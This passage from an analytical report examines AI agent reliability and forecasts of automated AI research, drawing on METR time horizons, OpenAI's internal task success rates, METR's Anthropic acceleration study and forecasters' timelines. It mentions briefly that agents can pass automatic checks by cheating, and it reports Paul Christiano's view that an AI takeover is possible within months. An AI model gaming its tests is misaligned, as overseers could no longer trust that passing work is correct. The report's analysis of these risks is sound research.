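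The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly marked, a perfect agent will score 98%, and its 99% horizon will appear to be zero. Test makers are far from this standard. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used.

A company faces the same problem when it tests an agent on its own work. To be confident that the agent was more than 99% reliable, the shop's engineers would have to review 300 fixes, at a cost of $9,000, and find nothing wrong. If they found one failure, they would have to review more. If the agent's maker then released a new model, the old results would be weaker evidence, as they are for a driverless car after a big software update.

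### Is the agent getting safer, or is the task just easy?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support the conclusion that an agent which has worked well for an hour can be trusted more in the next one, although Hamilton's falling hazard rate seems to suggest it.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent's hazard rate is constant within each task. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so its successes are mostly on easy ones. Its hazard rate averaged over all tasks then appears to fall, although it never changes during any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any logistic curve that isn't too steep, including the one fitted to Mythos Preview, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates. The same curve could equally come from tasks in which the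 hazard rate rises.

Running the same task several times can test whether the hazard rate is constant within tasks. If it is, succeeding four times out of four is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, even if some tasks are much harder than others. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one. But an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 in METR's data.

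Under Zhao's model, that suggests a rising hazard rate, as would happen if mistakes accumulated. It could also mean that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs for it. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because METR never ran the same task at several lengths.

Zhao's tests found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate in any model. In METR's original data, five leading models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer data, that pattern disappeared when he used only tasks METR had timed people doing. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, which Zhao says he checked. The negative result is more convincing than the rest because it relies only on the simple point about mixing easy and hard tasks.

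So an hour without mistakes is no reason for the shop to stop watching, because the job may just have been one of the easy ones.

### Can agents catch their own mistakes?

The compounding formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent can often recover. A coding agent whose change breaks a test can read the error message and try again. The formula should therefore use the chance of an unrepaired error. If an agent makes a mistake in one step in 100 but repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, it leaves an unrepaired error in only one step in 1,000, so it completes 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

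Agents correct their mistakes best when something outside them reveals the mistake. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their own answers, errors in earlier turns still caused some later errors. Deleting the earlier turns from the record worked better.

Repeated attempts can also help if there is a test to recognise a success. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed at least once in three tries 99.2% of the time. But attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 had both successes and failures on only about a third of METR's tasks between 90 minutes and three hours. If it succeeded half the time on those, three tries would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if attempts were independent. A majority vote among several attempts doesn't need such a test, but in Sinha and colleagues' experiments it lengthened runs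 only marginally.

Automatic checks are the most promising of these methods. Suppose an agent gets 90% of fixes right, and the shop's tests block nine in ten of the bad ones. About 1.1% of the fixes that pass will be bad, so the tests add almost one nine of reliability without any change to the model. The engineers can then apply the *c*/*L* rule to the remaining failures. This works for code because tests take little effort to write and run. It works less well for a market research report and for any task where the agent can pass the test by cheating.

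### What happens when agents repeat a task?

The most detailed measurements of consistency come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors and on 165 general assistant tasks from a test called GAIA, such as finding and combining information from the web. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the models allowed it, the group turned off deliberate randomness, so any differences between attempts came from other sources, such as varying server load.

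They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. Agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the wording of a request changed, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

The agents often failed at tasks they had already shown they could do. Newer models weren't reliably more consistent, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models have more ways to approach a task and therefore vary more from one run to the next. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

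Repeated runs in METR's data usually had the same result, which seems to conflict with this. But METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours in length, so many are either trivial or impossible for a given model, which then gets the same result every time. Agents are less consistent on tasks near the limit of what they can do.

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if its stated confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong, because people could check only those. The Princeton group asked agents how confident they were after each task. Average confidence was closer to average success in recent models than in older ones. That alone doesn't help a user choose what to check, because an agent could report 80% confidence on every task and be right 80% of the time. On GAIA, recent models' confidence was no better than older models' at separating right answers from wrong ones,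 and in some of the newest models it was worse.

On the customer service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

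The study has clear limits. Twenty-six tasks are too few to show much about 99% reliability, an AI model judged the safety violations, and each test connected the models to tools in only one way. GPT-6 Astra was released too late to be included.

Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy on one of the two tests and 79.5% on the other. The model's consistency scores, which combine results, methods and costs, are 0.61 and 0.84 out of 1. At 79.5% accuracy, skipping a $30 check saves money only if an uncaught failure costs less than about $146, and at 62.8% the limit falls to about $81.

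## Do gains on test tasks carry over to real work?

Most of the time horizons and reliability scores so far come from tests, which have to be tidier than real work. Outsiders had almost no figures on how agents did at an AI company's own work until September 2026, when OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents. It updated them in November. The rates have risen quickly, but they are much lower than you would expect from METR's time horizons.

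### Why agents do better on tests

To turn the shop's postcode bug into a test task, METR would give the agent a copy of the code, state which postcodes the form should accept, and write a program to check the result. The shop's engineer might start with only a customer's complaint that the checkout is broken. She would have to find the fault, remember that the warehouse software reads the same field, and ask a colleague whether the shop still delivers to Jersey.

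METR acknowledged such differences in its original study, in a list that Witkin quotes. A computer scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes.

Automatic scoring also makes a test resemble the models' training. A January note by one of the study's main authors (METR, 2026) points out that AI companies can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, and train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overestimating how models will do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which the note admits is hard.

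Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon of nearly five hours would be three to seven minutes on such tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. It isn't clear why. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so a time horizon might not describe those jobs at all.

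Finally, METR's hours are a newcomer's hours, and a project's own staff would need far fewer of them.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents assignments throughout the day, such as watching a training run for faults or writing code for an experiment. OpenAI counts each assignment as a task in its figures, and it counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

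Nobody timed a person doing the same work. For the September figures, OpenAI used its AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether it succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could change the success rate a lot. If the classifier could judge 80 tasks in 100 and counted 46% of those as successes, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

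The November 18 study counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This is a better measure of autonomy than September's success rate, which included tasks that succeeded only after a person intervened. It still doesn't measure unsupervised work, because a researcher can read the result before using it.

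By this measure, agents completed 46% of the tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. Those are large gains for seven months, although agents still failed or needed help on most tasks in both groups.

The rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI published some of these figures in its summary, and the Russian technology site iXBT adds others in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

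| Type of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users (inference code) | 25% |

Coding agents did worst at a kind of coding, even though METR measures their longest horizons in software. This is possibly because inference code has to make good use of expensive chips, while METR's tasks rarely require agents to use resources efficiently. Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure.

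### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

OpenAI warned that part of the rise might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI's September post gives some support to this, since agents' output grew notably between January and August in technical help and monitoring runs, the two types of work in the table with the highest success rates.

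Suppose a researcher's tasks are 20% monitoring and 80% inference code. At the rates in the table, agents succeed at 36% of them. If the mix shifts to half and half, the success rate rises to 52% without any improvement in the agents. But such a shift probably can't explain the whole increase. To add 23 percentage points, monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 points among tasks of the same estimated length.

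People also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which pushes success rates down. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. OpenAI's time bands correct for tasks getting longer, but not for tasks getting vaguer or trickier at a given length. If its researchers' tasks changed in that way, the published success rates understate how much the agents improved.

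These two effects work in opposite directions, and the published rates can't separate them. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would be more informative.

The rates could also all be too high. OpenAI's researchers say that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and an AI classifier could miss such mistakes too.

### Sixteen minutes

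The technology writer Ramez Naam bases his criticism of METR's chart on figures like these. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the 80% time horizons that forecasters infer for the latest models with those he derives from companies' internal data.

The inferred horizons come from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points, so a forecaster can use the ECI score of an untested model to estimate its horizon. At the index's recent rate of increase of 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

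For real work, Naam uses OpenAI's success rates by task length and a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and malfunctioning tools. The inferred horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

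Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so the evidence for this claim comes only from OpenAI.

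If Naam is right about the gap between test tasks and real work but wrong about how the horizon grows, the forecasts move by a year or two. Going from his figure of 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 7.2 doublings. Agents would reach 80% success on week-long tasks in December 2028 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or at the end of 2030 if it doubled every seven. The dates based on METR's tests ran from May 2027 to July 2028. Allowing for the insiders' speed already moved the earliest of those to 2028, so starting from Naam's figure adds less than a year at the fast pace. If he is also right about the growth, none of these dates is useful.

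### How much of the gap is real?

Few people dispute that AI agents do worse on real work than on test tasks, but they disagree about the size of the gap and what it means. OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. METR had warned in a January note that an agent with a horizon of several hours can't necessarily take over every shorter task. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team also expected real work to lag behind benchmarks.

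Up to a factor of three in the 33-fold figure depends on converting ECI scores into hours for models that METR hadn't tested. The last 80% horizon METR measured before its November update was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison is a little unfair to Naam, because OpenAI's October models were probably better than Mythos Preview.

Much of the remaining gap could come from the difference between newcomers and insiders. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same were true at OpenAI, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would count as 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's scale. The inferred nine hours would then be about two to seven times as long. Naam allows for an insider advantage of up to ten times, and rightly says that the full gap of 33 times is larger.

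But this explanation works only if OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for someone who already knew the project. OpenAI describes it as the time "a human" would take. If the estimates are for a competent person new to the project, the insiders' speed doesn't explain the difference, and the agents really are much worse at OpenAI's tasks than at METR's. OpenAI could settle this by timing its own staff on a sample of tasks and comparing the results with the classifier's estimates.

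The METR side of the comparison is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about the people it had timed. If those people were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That alone could mean a 33-fold gap is really anywhere from 14-fold to 76-fold. Including the human attempts that failed would raise METR's horizons by 28–47% and widen the gap. The doubling time barely changed in any of these tests, though ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

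Multiples of very short horizons may also be misleading. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's tasks, an agent that succeeds at 80% of nine-minute tasks will do almost as well on half-hour ones. The difference between Google's nine-minute horizon and OpenAI's 16-minute one would then mean very little, and a slight improvement could raise either to half an hour.

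### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check. It treats the two time bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and draws a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two rates. For October, this gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. That happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, though he used a different method.

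For March, the answer depends on how far one trusts a single number. The table shows what happens if the true success rate on 4–8 hour tasks in March was two points higher or lower than reported:

| March success rate on 4–8 hour tasks | March 50% horizon | March 80% horizon | Change in 80% horizon by October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 66 minutes | 22 minutes | Fell by a quarter |
| 13% (as reported) | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | Rose by 30% |
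| 15% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes | Nearly tripled |

At 50% success, the horizon at least doubled in every case, with a doubling time of 3.6 to 7 months, about the range METR has found on its tests. So agents' gains on tests seem to carry over to OpenAI's work at roughly the same pace, but from a much lower starting level. October's 50% horizon of a little over two hours is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours or so reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tests, and a large insider advantage could explain the whole gap.

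We can't tell from these two rates whether the horizon at 80% success grew or shrank. As reported, they support Naam, since growth of 30% in seven months is very slow. At that pace, agents would need more than eleven years to get from 16 minutes to a working week, compared with less than three years using the 15% figure. Naam had OpenAI's monthly rates for tasks of several lengths, so his estimate should be more stable than this one. But he compares June with October, and the ECI trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. Changes in how researchers used agents could easily hide a doubling, especially since OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems in July and August.

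The slower growth at 80% may still be real. Agents could be learning to finish long tasks some of the time while still making silly mistakes on short ones, as the Princeton results on consistency suggest. That would be bad news for anyone hoping to stop checking the agents' work. Another few months of OpenAI's data should help, provided the company doesn't change its method again, as it did between September and November.

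Agents can also be useful when their success rates are low. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone, according to a METR report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam's figures are therefore a better argument against forecasts of unsupervised work than against forecasts of faster AI research.

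### Tasks without a right answer

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that a classifier can mark as done or not done, which leaves out some of the most important work in research. No program can measure whether a new research direction is worth a year of work, and the researcher may not know until the year is over. This also makes such judgement hard to train by reinforcement learning, which needs a score.

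METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks of this kind. In one, models design new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers score the designs. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on the results. In another task, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

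A second summary from Newsroom America repeats this but sounds more hopeful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Models could be above the bar and still not have produced a design that METR wants, if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a METR researcher might find a design competent and interesting to read but not worth spending weeks building. If the bar does mean usefulness, the two claims are hard to reconcile.

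Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed METR's more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness in their own agents, which they say lack "research taste". They credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) developed some of the ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The researchers were relying on memory, and may have forgotten where an idea came from or wanted the credit themselves. One of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage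 for long.

Forecasters have much less to extrapolate from for evaluation design than for coding. METR can estimate a doubling time for software because it has human completion times for hundreds of tasks. For evaluation design, the published summaries contain only two verbal grades a year apart, "clearly below" and "borderline above", and nobody can calculate a rate of progress from those. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

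## What do expert surveys, forecasters and prediction markets expect?

METR can extrapolate a trend for coding tasks, but nobody has a similar trend for research judgement or for when a company will stop checking its agents' work. To predict when these developments will happen, forecasters combine several kinds of evidence and then use their own judgement. Their estimates range from 2027 to 2116.

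The latest date comes from the 2023 survey mentioned in the first section. AI Impacts, a research project, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year difference comes mostly from wording, which is a good reason not to rely on either date.

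The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts narrower questions. The panel's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon of any AI agent at the end of 2026 was about 3.4 hours. This forecast can be checked against METR's measurements.

The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts much like a prediction market, but users compete for accuracy instead of money. Its question on when the first general AI system will arrive requires the AI to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, among other tests. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date by years, even if agents were already doing most office work unsupervised.

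Individual forecasters have been more specific about agents. The main ones covered here are Ajeya Cotra of METR, the AI Futures Project and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Forecast | Event | Value | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 50% by 2047 | General AI; assumes no major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines beat people at every occupation | 50% by 2116 | General AI; same assumption |
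| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Best 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Agents |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Best 50% time horizon at end of 2026 | 24 hours | Agents |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Same | Over 100 hours | Agents |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Coding agents; unclear whether it allowed for a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | AI research; only if nobody substantially slows down |
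| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | General AI; same condition |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | Under 50% in 2027 | AI research |

None of these forecasts is about unsupervised work as such. The time horizons measure capability, and the milestones describe what AI could replace.

### How AI Futures builds a date

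The AI Futures Project has the most elaborate method of the forecasters in the table. Its original model started from METR's time horizons. The group chose a horizon at which an agent would count as an Automated Coder, meaning it would be worth more to a company than its human software engineers, and then estimated how much "effective compute" a model would need to reach that horizon. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms, so a company can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many.

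*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the result depends on judgement. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that newly tested models had stayed on METR's fast trend, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

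His date is earlier than the trend alone implies. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2029. The model reaches that point more than a year sooner, presumably because it assumes that AI will speed up its own development.

By August the group had become dissatisfied with using time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its members say they don't know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also report strong disagreement about whether the trend should bend upward, and the different assumptions can lead to very different dates. They added two other ways to set the threshold, coding uplift and revenue.

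Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the AI companies. The group's preferred method extrapolates the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no speed-up. In an invented example, the uplift is 1.5 and the excess over one doubles every six months. The excess grows from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4, so engineers are five times as fast after 18 months. Engineers could easily think the uplift is 1.5 today when it is really 1.25, in which case they would reach that point six months later.

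Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because it comes from paying customers. But a company can also earn more by selling the same model to more customers.

These additions moved the dates only slightly, and the group said it felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers investigated this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, records of code changes, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people.

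The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward, according to a chart in the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR calculates that progress since then has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Outsiders could hardly have seen this speed-up. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. The Indian Express reports that three of those models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

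The confidence interval doesn't cover every way the estimate could be wrong. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. The index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. METR therefore gave a less precise overall estimate than 1.9, putting the speed-up at around two times and saying it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

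METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large role at the start, in late 2025. Anthropic removed the evidence for both judgements from the public version.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions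 but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

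METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant ones. It wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the 11 weeks.

Trust in the study depends on trust in METR. The group accepts donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mother Jones reports that one co-author turned down a job offer from Anthropic received during the project. METR now requires staff who receive such an offer to withdraw from the work.

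In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, whereas an AI company trying to impress investors would be expected to overstate it.

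### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that rising spending explains much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument with an explicit model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

Tadepalli's point is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI lets them come up with and code ten times as many experiments, the company has a strong incentive to buy enough computing power to run them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

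software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both labour and research compute grow tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% combines the two, AI labour's true share is roughly 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that this share is below half.

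METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. But Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and doesn't show that it happened. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, it would be fair to partly credit AI for them too.

Whether each further speed-up needs a proportional increase in research compute matters more for the next few years than for the past year. AI labour can become cheaper and better with each new model, but research compute requires chips, electricity and money. If speed-ups do need proportionally more compute, Anthropic will find them harder to repeat.

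OpenAI published a conflicting result in November. When it studied how AI was affecting its own research, it found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones. Yet many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, or one of the two measurements may be misleading. It would be rash to assume that the whole industry is moving twice as fast because one company seems to be.

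### What the November update changed

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts that focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. Lifland and his co-authors all now expect it in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development.

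They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their calculation was roughly as follows. METR found that progress had reached 1.9 times its old pace, an increase of 0.9, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a pace of about 1.7 times. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times is correct, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

They then used several methods to get a date:

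| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
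| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The full AI Futures model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. If Anthropic's index overstates recent progress, several of the dates will be too early.

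The February 2027 date also depends on a strong assumption about "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In the median run that matches METR's figure, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the views of OpenAI's researchers, who said their agents lacked research taste, or METR's staff, who considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, a median human researcher might not have designed anything METR wanted either. The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the model's runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

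They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and couldn't settle on why their earlier model had been wrong. Their new dates are best seen as a first reaction to one surprising report.

### Who moved, and who didn't

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called METR's study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

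She argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. AI becomes more capable through better software and more training compute. If each normally provides half the growth and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for uncertainty about these steps, she estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about ten times.

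Cotra's estimate is close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is some reassurance, but METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, and Cotra's figure is sensitive to her starting point. If the pace of progress rose only 1.4-fold, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would need to be a little over three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

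Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already passed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI was contributing much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Paul Christiano's reaction was more extreme. According to Mowshowitz, he expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. He wants companies to pause until they have better alignment and security. His 2023 forecast, described in the section on driverless cars, was much less aggressive. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, whose board he sits on.

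The number of alarmed people adds little to the evidence, because they were mostly reacting to the same redacted report and belong to a small community whose members read each other's drafts. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Cotra's post before she published it, and Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married.

Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly. He thinks METR's findings matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying, and that forecasters who were shocked should have revised their forecasts months earlier. He still puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, but "not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028.

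Others doubted that the report showed much. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said it was "missing too much", and Cotra herself agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Naam, whose figures for real work appear in the previous section, thinks the influential forecasts are wrong about what agents can do now and how fast they are improving.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2026

Cotra made her prediction on 14 January 2026, when the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. She reasoned in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend would take it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a time horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

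By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours. Her forecast was decent even though her median was too low, because the result is at the edge of her range, where a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one result in five.

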